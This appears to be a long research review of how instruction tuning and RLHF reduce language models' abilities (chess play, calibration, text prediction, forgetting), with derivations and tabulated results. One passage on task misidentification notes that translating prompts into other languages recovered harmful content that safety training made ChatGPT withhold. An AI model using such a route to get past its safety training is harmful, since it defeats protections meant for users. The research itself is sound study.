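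Claude's summary of the *ChessBench* (2026) results attributes such failures to models losing track of the board. Its main evidence is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But the model still made illegal moves 27% of the time when it only had to copy a move from the list, so losing track of the board cannot be the whole problem. These figures date from July 2026, and newer models may do better.

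Some systems described as language models get their strength from a chess engine. Queen, which Princeton researchers released in October 2026, has a rating of 2,697. It combines a small language model, which writes out the moves and the reasons for them, with a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. Without that network, the rating was 514 and the model lost all 32 of its games, as Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, trained a language model on chess directly, fine-tuning Qwen3 8B until it played nearly as well as much larger reasoning models. A current model's rating can therefore depend on added chess training as much as on how tuning affected its original skill.

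### The comparison that would settle the question

When people prompt them in the usual way, some chat models play chess much worse than they can, and a prompt that restores the game record can recover a good part of the difference. This evidence does not show that RLHF destroys chess ability, but it does not rule out a partial loss either, because no published test compares a base model that plays well with the tuned model made from it, using the same game records for both.

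A good test would start with a base model that clearly plays well when it continues a PGN record. Researchers would save a version after SFT and another after preference training, with no chess in either stage. They would give every version the same raw records, as well as chat prompts with worked examples and repeated moves. If the tuned versions did worse only in ordinary chat, the prompt would be the problem. If they did worse under every prompt, and brief chess training with a good prompt did not close the gap, a real loss of ability would be more likely.

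The researchers should measure both how well each version plays and how well it predicts human moves. A tuned model might earn a higher rating by choosing stronger moves but become worse at predicting the mistakes of weak players. Ratings alone would not show that decline. Log loss on records of real games would show it, and so would a count of how often the model's top choice matched the move played.

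Researchers may have to train their own models, because open models that play chess badly are no use as a starting point. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows that this is feasible. It describes models pretrained on 54 billion tokens of online games, by players with average ratings from 800 to 3,000, and then trained further on about 156,000 chess puzzles. Researchers could pretrain a model on a mix of such games and ordinary text, then tune it only on conversations. This would show how assistant training affects the chess play of a model whose training data is fully known.

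## Explanations of why tuning could lower performance

The losses described in the preceding sections differ and may have more than one cause. After tuning, GPT-4's average exam score barely changed but its calibration worsened. The tuned Gemma 3 models recalled far fewer facts than their base versions, and how well GPT-4o played chess depended heavily on the prompt. Researchers have proposed five main explanations, which differ on what tuning damages and what should repair it.

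### Rewards that sharpen probabilities

RLHF raises the probability of text that scores well, so it may make a model too sure of its favourite answers. The size of this effect follows from the RLHF objective, which has an exact solution. For a single prompt, with π_ref again as the reference model and β as the strength of the KL penalty, the ideal tuned model gives an answer y with reward r(y) the probability

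> π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this result with calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gets there with algebra alone. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log( π*(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β · log Z. Putting this in place of the reward in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

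> E[ r(y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = β · log Z − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term on the right does not depend on π, the model in training. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

A constructed case shows what this does to a model's probabilities. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and β is 0.5.

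| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward / β) | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 7.39 | 3.69 | 0.784 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.82 | 0.173 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.042 |

The products sum to Z = 4.71, and dividing each product by Z gives the last column. Answer A is still the top choice, so accuracy does not change. However, if the reference probabilities are the true ones, the average log loss rises from 1.03 to 1.28. GPT-4's exam results follow this pattern, as do many of the survey predictions that Sorensen and colleagues collected.

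The top choice stays the same here only because the answer that was already most likely also gets the highest reward. If the rewards were 0, 0.5 and 1 instead, the tuned probabilities would be 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, and C would come first. If all three rewards were equal, tuning would not change the probabilities.

The formula predicts more sharpening when β is small compared with the differences in reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the KL penalty preserves the base model's variety. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The penalty makes training resemble Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence.

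GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to argue that the penalty often preserves very little. Dividing the solution for one answer by the solution for another removes Z:

> π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp( ( r(A) − r(B) ) / β )

The ratio between two outputs' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 in the constructed case would raise A's probability from 0.784 to 0.99997. At 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a weak penalty, a difference of 0.01 in reward multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. The mathematics is the same in both papers, so the dispute is about which values of β and which rewards developers use.

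Real training can also narrow a model's output more than the formula predicts, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which analyses rewards of 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. With a weak KL penalty, the ideal solution gives almost no probability to invalid answers and keeps the base model's proportions among the valid ones. A network may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to write one valid answer every time. Suppose one version of a model always writes the same valid answer, at a KL divergence of 5 from the base model, and another writes varied answers, 98% of them valid, at a divergence of 0.5. With a penalty weight of β, the objective is 1 − 5β for the repetitive version and 0.98 − 0.5β for the varied one, so the repetitive version scores higher whenever β is below about 0.004. The paper predicts this collapse only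 qualitatively.

This explains a loss on structured text only if sharpening on chat prompts carries over to other text, because the formula applies to one prompt at a time and developers apply rewards to chat requests, not to columns of figures. It might carry over, since the same weights produce both, but the evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that tuned models concentrated probability mainly when continuing their own output, which suggests that the effect is mostly limited to text similar to what tuning rewards. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found tuned models overconfident on multiple-choice text without chat markers. Baldelli and colleagues lowered most models' perplexity on ordinary text by training them only on random numbers, as one would expect if changing a model's confidence on one kind of text also changes it on very different kinds.

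Sharpening also does not explain cases where the order of the answers changed and there is no sign that a reward favoured the new order. For example, Llama 2 7B did worse in the Shannon game after tuning, and the Gemma 3 models did worse at recalling areas. Rewards also cannot explain losses in performance that appear after SFT alone, such as the one Jang and colleagues measured when they asked OLMo 2 to sample from a stated distribution.

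### Skills that tuning overwrites

Tuning can make a model forget skills even when it involves no reward. A network uses the same weights for many skills, and each tuning step changes those weights to improve answers to the tuning prompts. If the tuning data contains no lists of game moves, nothing in the loss discourages changes that make the model worse at them. Researchers call severe cases catastrophic forgetting.

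If this explanation is right, losses should be largest in skills that are absent from the tuning data, and mixing in ordinary text should prevent them. Ouyang and colleagues' results fit both predictions, since adding pretraining text to RLHF reversed most of InstructGPT's losses. The evidence fits a third prediction less well. No prompt should recover a lost skill, but four worked examples brought InstructGPT's SFT model back to GPT-3's level on DROP.

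A milder version of the idea explains such cases better. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* proposes that a model implicitly infers what task a prompt sets, and that fine-tuning skews this inference towards the tasks in the tuning data. On this account, the skill survives but the model applies it less often. Suppose a model continues a series correctly 90% of the time when it reads the prompt as a series, and 10% of the time when it reads it as a request for conversation. If tuning lowers the chance of the first reading from 95% to 40%, accuracy falls from 86% to 42%, even though the model's accuracy under each reading is unchanged.

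If the model is misidentifying the task, a prompt that looks less like the tuning data should help. Experiments in an artificial setting confirmed this. Tuning data is mostly English, so the test on real models was to translate the prompts into other languages. This recovered in-context learning that instruction tuning had suppressed, as well as harmful content that safety training had taught ChatGPT to withhold. Translating a prompt adds no knowledge and changes no weights, so it could not have restored a skill that tuning had erased.

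*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) concluded that instruction tuning fails to add knowledge or skills. This fits the view that tuning mostly changes which abilities a prompt brings out. That view would explain gains in performance as well as losses.

Tuning may erase some skills outright. The tuned Gemma 3 models never produced some facts that their base versions recalled from the same prompts, and Li and colleagues could not bring tuned models back to their base models' perplexity with further training. However, tuned code models that had become bad at filling gaps caught up fully with their base versions after the same extra training. Qwen2.5-Coder's long extra pretraining also did not harm its sampling, so large changes to the weights do not always cause forgetting.

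### Acting against predicting

Better training might avoid the side effects described so far, but Li and colleagues suggest that part of the loss is unavoidable, because acting requires a model to assign different probabilities than predicting does.

One explanation starts from the fact that a prompt rarely determines everything about the text that follows. A base model samples from all the documents that could continue the prompt, and it depends heavily on the most recent words, so one badly chosen token can send the rest of the text astray. If each token has a 1% chance of being a mistake, a 200-token answer has an 87% chance of containing at least one. At 0.1% per token, the chance falls to 18%. The first mistake probably makes others more likely, because a model tends to continue in keeping with what it has already written. Anyone training a model to write long answers therefore has good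 reason to suppress unlikely tokens.

A model also plans better when it can predict what it will do next. In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the reward from the best available action plus the expected value of the next situation. Suppose an essay could continue with a well-organised comparison worth 1.0 or a digression worth 0.4. A model that picks between them at random can expect 0.7, while one that can commit to the comparison gets 1.0. Li and colleagues think this is why tuned models repeat the same long phrases across answers, since a model can reliably write a good continuation from those phrases.

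The concentration involves more than a lack of variety. When the researchers adjusted the sampling so that the tuned Llama 2 70B was about as varied as the base model, the base model was still less confident than the tuned one, even on text the base model had generated by always choosing its most likely token.

Committing to one continuation does not help a model predict text. If human authors continue with a comparison 60% of the time, the best forecast gives it a probability of 0.6, not 0.99. Li and colleagues conclude that a model of fixed capacity must trade the ability to predict text against the ability to commit to one continuation.

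These premises show that no single distribution can be best for both jobs, but they don't rule out one model doing both, because a model produces a separate distribution for each context. It could give the comparison a probability of 0.99 after a marker that opens the assistant's turn and 0.6 in the middle of a web page, since the mathematics of probability doesn't link the two numbers.

Writing good answers and predicting text unavoidably conflict only where the contexts are identical. This happens with a recorded conversation with some other assistant, because the text up to the reply looks just like a request to the tuned model. To write a good answer, the model should put most of its probability on its own wording, but to predict the recorded reply, it should spread probability over the wordings the other assistant might have used. This may be why tuned models predicted even chat data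 worse than base models did. The conflict is avoidable for a number series without chat markers, since a model can easily distinguish it from a request for help.

Storing two kinds of behaviour must use some of a network's capacity, but the amount may be tiny. In the Seed-OSS family, adding instruction data to pretraining left the loss on ordinary text almost unchanged, though the model learned from that data to imitate good answers, whereas RLHF trains a model to maximise a reward.

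There is also direct evidence that a model can learn to switch its behavior in response to a token. *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studied tuned models that attended too little to information in the prompt. The researchers added a special token to the training instructions whose answers depended on that information. After training, the models attended more to the user's text when the token was present, and they followed general instructions about as well as before. A token that tells the model to predict a document could in principle work the same way.

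Conditioning would only help if developers trained for it, because ordinary tuning does not reward a model for keeping its uncertainty about other people's documents. Li and colleagues suggest a system that chooses when to call an acting model or a predicting model, which would avoid the conflict but require running two models.

### Prior beliefs that examples do not override

Tuning may also make a model rely more on what it has already learned and less on the prompt. Sorensen and colleagues suspected this when they found that tuned models adapted poorly to an individual's survey answers. Alternatively, they suggested, developers may optimise too heavily for tasks with one right answer or overfit models to particular benchmarks.

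If strong prior beliefs explain the lower performance, their effect should shrink as examples accumulate, which can be tested. In the earlier example of a person who answers yes to 7 of 8 questions, the models with weak and strong starting beliefs assign another yes probabilities of 0.80 and 0.53. After 80 answers in the same proportion, the probabilities would be 0.87 and 0.67, and after 1,000 they would be 0.87 and 0.84. The effect of sharpening need not shrink, because a model can keep exaggerating its confidence however many examples it has seen.

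SFT could strengthen a model's prior beliefs even without a reward signal. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) tracked how much models relied on the prompt during instruction tuning. Reliance rose at first, as expected, then fell as tuning continued. According to *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), they attributed the fall to the many training examples that ask for answers the model already knows. Tuning on these examples reinforces recall from memory, even when the prompt also contains the answer.

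Several studies from 2026 compare base and tuned models on prompts that contradict known facts. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as a statement that Lionel Messi plays basketball, followed by the same sentence cut off before the sport. In another version, a short passage elaborated on the falsehood with details about Messi's NBA career. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model followed the false statement, before and after tuning.

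| Model | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models far more likely to reject a single false sentence, but it barely protected two of them against a false passage. Pandere and colleagues read this as scepticism towards unsupported claims, which is an improvement for an assistant.

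The same result looks worse when the task is to continue structured text. A sentence followed by the start of the same sentence is a simple repeated pattern, and a good text predictor should complete it with the same word, whether or not the sentence is true. The tuned models did this less than half as often as their base versions. The longer passages contained the false answer three to five times and ended with a question and the start of its answer, so the extra repetition or the familiar format may have led the tuned models to give the false answer as much as the apparent evidence did.

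The researchers also looked for the cause in the models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In each model, eight or nine of the ten heads that most influenced whether it answered from memory or from the prompt were the same before and after tuning. Suppressing five heads that favoured the prompt lowered the base models' rate of following it by 31 to 83 percentage points, while suppressing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. Tuning evidently changed how strongly existing components act rather than destroying them, which is evidence against forgetting as the cause here. However, all three models were small, and most of the prompts were about athletes.

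Results were less uniform in a broader test. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) contradicted facts that the model knew, using 19 kinds of wording that ranged from flat assertion to hearsay and sarcasm. They then asked one yes-or-no question about the true answer and one about the false answer, and counted the model as following the prompt only if it rejected the truth and accepted the falsehood. Tuned models in the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families generally followed the prompt less than base models or about equally. The clear exception was Qwen3 8B, whose tuned version agreed with the false statements 18.1% more than its base version. For the smallest Llama model, statements that expressed certainty or doubt swayed the base version more, while statements that cited a source swayed the tuned version more.

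*Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that tuning reduced the effect of added sentences in one test and had no consistent effect in another. On factual questions, added sentences lowered the performance of three base models by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5%, and of their tuned versions by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5%. On questions from the World Values Survey, which have no correct answers to remember, tuning made Gemma 2 9B less consistent and made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B more consistent.

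These studies support the claim that tuned models usually resist false statements of fact better than base models do. Extending that claim to examples in a prompt requires a further inference. Relying on memory makes sense for the capital of France, but a model has no memory of a new number series or a stranger's opinions, so resisting the prompt there would be an error. The mixed survey results suggest that resistance learned on facts may not transfer to such cases in a simple way.

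### Chat templates and unfamiliar formats

The remaining explanation is that the chat format lowers performance. In pretraining data, a chess move directly follows its move number, but the chat format puts markers between them, so the text no longer resembles a record from that data. If this explanation is right, removing the markers should restore much of the performance.

Wang and colleagues tested this with a retrieval task. They hid one sentence in a long, unrelated text and measured how many of its key words a model reproduced when prompted for it. They ran eight base models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and their tuned versions on 400 prompts each. Most tuned models made more errors than their base models when the prompt used the chat template. Without the template, errors fell sharply, and some tuned models did better than their base versions. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat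 model recovered 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it.

With the template, the models also directed less attention to the user's text and more to the assistant's. To check whether this shift caused the errors, the researchers raised the attention on the user's text. The 13B model's score rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, which closed a little under half of the gap to its score without the template. The same intervention slightly lowered its score on DROP, so attention is probably only part of the cause. The researchers trace the shift to training examples that a model can answer from memory. If so, the template cues the strong prior beliefs described above, and the two explanations overlap.

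Chat templates can also reduce variety. *The Price of Format* (2025) found that structured chat templates significantly narrowed the range of meanings and topics in tuned models' outputs, compared with a simpler prompt. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), researchers asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time. With chat templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also compared it to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow.

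Several of the losses in earlier sections cannot come from the template, because the testers did not use one. Merrill and colleagues gave base and tuned Llama models the same raw numbers, and the tuned models' forecasts of epidemics still went wrong. Pandere and colleagues gave both versions of each model identical tokens without any chat markers. Sorensen and colleagues tried three formats for each tuned model and kept the best, and steerability still fell. Defenders of the format explanation can reply that raw text is unfamiliar to a model whose recent training was all on chats, but this would attribute the losses to changed weights, much like the explanation that tuning skews how models infer tasks.

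### What each explanation predicts

More than one of these causes can operate in the same model, and a single result rarely isolates one. The best ways to tell them apart are adding worked examples to the prompt, training the tuned model further on the affected task, and testing a model that has had SFT but no RLHF. The table gives the expected outcome of each test if only one explanation applied, with the two versions of forgetting listed separately.

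| Explanation | Few-shot prompts | Further fine-tuning on the task | SFT without RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards sharpen probabilities | Top answers are right, but probabilities stay too extreme | Brief training with log loss restores the probabilities | No loss, because SFT uses no reward |
| Forgetting, skill erased | Little or no help | Slow recovery, like learning the skill anew | Loss wherever the SFT data lacks the skill |
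| Forgetting, task misidentified | Large recovery, because examples make the task clear | Fast recovery | Loss on prompts that resemble the SFT data |
| Acting against predicting | Help only if the examples mark the text as something to predict | Prediction recovers, but acting suffers unless the contexts differ | Smaller loss, because SFT still trains the model to predict written answers |
| Strong prior beliefs | The gap narrows slowly as examples accumulate | Fast recovery if the training answers depend on the prompt | Loss if the model already knew most of the SFT answers |
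| Format mismatch | Partial recovery in chat, near-full recovery as raw text | Fast recovery if training uses the test's format | Loss as soon as SFT introduces the template |

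## Training experiments on causes and remedies

Most comparisons so far involve models whose developers changed several things between the base and tuned versions. Researchers who train the models themselves can start every run from the same weights and vary one stage at a time. In their experiments, SFT has often harmed other abilities more than reinforcement learning has, but mostly when the reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers rather than text that people prefer. Several remedies reduce the harm, though hardly anyone has tried them on number series or game records.

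### What RLHF adds to SFT

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared LLaMA 7B models after SFT and after RLHF. They trained one set of models to summarise Reddit posts and took another set, trained to follow instructions, from an earlier project. They used GPT-4 to judge the outputs against reference answers.

The RLHF models had higher win rates than the SFT models on both familiar and new kinds of input. The summarisation models all got worse by about the same amount when given news articles instead of Reddit posts. But among the instruction-following models, the RLHF model got worse by much less than the SFT model when given requests with several connected steps.

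RLHF also made the summaries less varied. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts, and the RLHF model's summaries of a given post were far more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. The reward model alone cannot explain this second effect, because variety across posts stayed about as high as with SFT when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries. They found no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, but suspected that their measures did not suit long answers.

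Kirk and colleagues found that raising the KL penalty made the summaries of each post less varied, although by the formula in the previous section a stronger penalty should preserve variety. Raising the penalty also lowered the quality of the summaries, as expected. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, and real training may stop somewhere quite different.

SFT can reduce variety too. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured the variety of next-token probabilities and of finished outputs after each stage of a controlled training run. SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two measures differently.

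### Reinforcement learning with and without SFT

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, separated the stages more fully. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint they trained several versions on the same mathematics problems. Some had only SFT, on either one worked solution per problem or all the available solutions (about 23 per problem). Others had SFT followed by reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning without SFT.

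The reinforcement learning used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a problem and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A program computed the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the correct one and adding a small bonus for the right format.

On six general benchmarks outside mathematics, both kinds of SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while direct reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The training objective may not be the only reason for the difference, because the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was 40 times as high in the SFT runs.

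Direct reinforcement learning from the checkpoint at 4 billion tokens also raised the share of GSM8K problems solved at the first attempt from about 2% to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens onwards, it solved more problems at the first attempt than SFT on one solution per problem, and about as many as SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

It was less reliable on harder competition problems, where it still performed worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics to pretraining narrowed that gap, but making the model four times as large did not. It was also less reliable between 4 and 10 billion tokens, where some runs failed to improve only because of their random seed. The main results exclude those runs.

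The experiment is also relevant to whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reported that models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt, but fewer when each gets many. It concluded that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions.

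Bansal and colleagues reproduced the narrowing only when reinforcement learning followed SFT. In that case, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. When they skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to the same checkpoint, both scores rose. They suggest that SFT had already shown the model solutions to the same problems, so reinforcement learning could only refine them. They did not use different problems in the two stages to test this.

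The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because 32 attempts may be too few to reveal what a base model can do. Suppose it solves a problem 1% of the time. Its pass@32 is then 1 − 0.99³², or about 28%. Raising its success rate to 5% lifts pass@32 to 81%, but the base model would almost certainly have solved the problem within 1,000 attempts. A higher pass@32 therefore shows that the model finds solutions more easily, but not that it can produce solutions it never could before.

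These results do not rule out RLHF as a cause, because the experiments rewarded correct mathematical answers rather than answers people preferred. A program that checks answers gives all correct ones the same reward, so training does not favor a change in wording once the model is right. A reward model may always score some other style slightly higher, so training can keep moving the model away from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues did use human preferences, and most of their largest model's drop in performance on SQuADv2 came in the RLHF stage.

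### Why a model forgets less when it trains on its own answers

Reinforcement learning is normally "on-policy", meaning the model trains on answers it has just written. SFT usually trains it on answers from another source. Two papers from 2025 identify this difference as the main reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) took tuned Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained each on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, and tested it on the tasks it had not trained on. Reinforcement learning with checked answers caused no noticeable drop, while SFT on answers from Llama 3.3 70B caused large drops. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting from SFT, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data. The learning rate is therefore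 unlikely to explain all of Bansal and colleagues' result.

Fresh data did more than the KL penalty to protect the models from forgetting. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the balance of learning and forgetting stayed similar, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. SFT on correct answers the model had written before training still caused considerable forgetting, but having the model write new answers at the start of each pass reduced it substantially.

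This result is surprising in theory. If π* is the ideal model for the new task and π is the model in training, the two methods amount to

> SFT: minimise KL( π* ‖ π )
>
> Reinforcement learning: minimise KL( π ‖ π* )

The SFT version heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to an answer that π* would produce, so it should encourage the model to cover both old and new behaviour. The reinforcement learning version lets a model concentrate its probability on a few good answers, which seems likely to cause forgetting.

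Chen and colleagues simulated reinforcement learning and SFT with bell curves, one for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the model was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old curve against 0.64 for SFT. When the model had two bell curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other largely unchanged, while SFT shifted probability away from the old one and lost 0.12 of the overlap. The second case is probably closer to reality because a language model has many kinds of behaviour, but the simulation is only an illustration.

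Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, attribute the difference to how much each method changes the model. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method so that a bad choice would not decide the result. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their scores on six other tests, including HellaSwag and the code test HumanEval.

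A small example shows how two models can be equally accurate but differ in how far they have moved. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to look at a handwritten digit and name any digit that was even if the image was even, or odd if it was odd. Suppose the image shows a 4, and the network starts with a probability of 0.3 on 4, 0.2 on 8 and 0.5 on odd digits. Both of these trained networks would always be right:

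| Answer | Before training | Own correct answers, rescaled | Labels that always say 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Odd digits | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence from the start | | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Of all networks that always answer correctly, the one that diverges least from the original keeps only the original's correct answers and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the solution closest to the original that the network can represent. The result of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) depends on its labels, so it need not be the closest solution.

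In the digit experiment, the divergence on the new task predicted forgetting almost perfectly, regardless of training method (R² = 0.96 for the best version of the measure, where 1 is a perfect fit). The fit was weaker in the language models, at 0.71. SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore preserve skills as well as reinforcement learning does, with suitable data.

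Chen and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own earlier correct answers wasn't safe, although by this argument it should have been. A fixed set of samples contains only a few of the answers the model might give, and training on it repeatedly may push the model towards those few.

By this argument, classic RLHF should get some of the same protection because PPO is on-policy, but only as long as the reward does not push the model far from its starting point. DPO often trains on pairs of answers collected in advance. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a related method, SimPO, on such pairs, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The DPO stage of Apertus 1.5, by contrast, used the model's own answers, and it raised scores.

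### Losses that a little training reverses

In 2026, researchers fine-tuned a range of already tuned models on another model's answers to everyday chat prompts. The models mostly kept their scores on general knowledge and instruction following, but some became much worse at competition mathematics. Answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 also harmed Qwen models, so copying a weaker model was not the only cause.

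A small amount of further training usually recovered most of the lost performance. The training data included no competition mathematics, only chat answers that each model had written before the first round of fine-tuning. Such a small amount of unrelated data is very unlikely to have retaught the models the mathematics. Starting a reply with a few words from the original model's solution also helped.

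The researchers think the fine-tuning had made the models reason in an unfamiliar style. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of answers, with one label in the prompt marking the model's own answers and another marking the other model's. Performance on mathematics fell only when the prompt had the second label. They also trained models on lists of three-digit numbers written by another model. These lists were harder to predict than chat answers but did much less harm, as one would expect if style were the problem. The number-list experiment is one of the few here to use structured text, although only as training data.

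Most of these runs trained a small set of added weights. When the researchers changed all the weights instead, Qwen models still recovered, but Llama 70B did not fully recover. Reinforcement learning on competition problems did not consistently restore performance either.

These results can be reconciled with those of Li and colleagues, who could not fully restore tuned models' text prediction with further training. The experiments used different measures. Mathematics problems are scored on the final answer, so a model may need only to return to a method it has already learned. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to every token in text by thousands of authors, and restoring one method would not correct all of those probabilities.

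The damage also came from different kinds of training. Li and colleagues started with models that had been through a developer's full post-training, while the 2026 runs added a short round of fine-tuning to a finished model. Li and colleagues' comparison was also stricter, because they gave the base model the extra training too, so the tuned model had to catch up with a base model that was itself improving. The 2026 experiments did not measure perplexity on web pages before and after the recovery training, which would show whether probabilities recover along with mathematics scores.

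### Preference training from a fixed starting point

Controlled tests of preference training itself give less consistent results. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) gave three small tuned models a further round of preference training, using six methods in turn. GPT-5.4-mini then scored the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of questions in eight categories. The table covers three of the methods. ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one objective.

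| Model | Category | Before | PPO | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | All | 4.84 | 4.94 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Coding | 4.75 | 3.75 | 4.10 | 3.70 |
| SmolLM3 3B | Extraction | 4.50 | 4.95 | 4.70 | 4.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | All | 6.33 | 6.23 | 6.45 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Coding | 4.80 | 5.05 | 5.15 | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Extraction | 7.15 | 6.95 | 7.50 | 2.20 |
| Qwen3 4B | All | 7.35 | 7.37 | 7.39 | 5.41 |
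| Qwen3 4B | Coding | 6.50 | 6.10 | 6.45 | 4.55 |
| Qwen3 4B | Extraction | 9.00 | 9.30 | 8.85 | 6.95 |

PPO, the method closest to classic RLHF, barely changed the averages. Extraction (pulling facts out of a text) improved in two of the three models. ORPO made the Llama model much worse in every category, including writing, which looks more like a failed training run than a decline specific to structured text.

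SmolLM3's coding score fell under five of the six methods. All five falls are measured from the same starting score, so they are weaker evidence than five independent falls. If that starting score was high by chance, every method would look harmful. The training also changed the models only slightly, through a small set of added weights, so the lack of change in the average scores does not show what a developer's full RLHF stage would do.

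### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

Longer preference training can lower a model's scores on other tasks. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on conversations and then trained it to write answers that a reward model scored highly. In each round of their main experiments, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and was then trained on the highest-scoring one. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

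Their remedy needs no further training. It mixes the weights from before and after the preference stage:

> θ_mixed = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

Each θ is the full list of a model's weights, and α ranges from 0 (the earlier model) to 1 (the later model). If a weight was 0.40 before the preference stage and 0.90 after it, an α of 0.2 sets it to 0.50.

Each value of α gives a different model, and plotting these models' scores on the other tests against their rewards produces a trade-off curve. A remedy is better if its curve is higher, because the model keeps more ability at the same reward. Averaging had a better curve than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights.

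It also beat replaying pretraining text on two of three groups of tests, even when the replay used four times as much text as there was preference data. Mixing in pretraining text had worked well for InstructGPT, but the replayed sample here covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

The best mixture differs between layers. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the scores on the other tests. They suggest that early layers handle basic features of language that every task needs, so two versions of those layers can complement each other.

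Their layer-wise method therefore gives each block its own ratio:

> θ_mixed, block k = (1 − α_k) · θ_before, block k + α_k · θ_after, block k

The program searches for the ratios that give the highest reward while keeping their average equal to a chosen α. This search improved the trade-off curve further. Using six or nine blocks instead of three worked slightly less well, probably because more ratios make it easier to raise the reward while making everything else worse.

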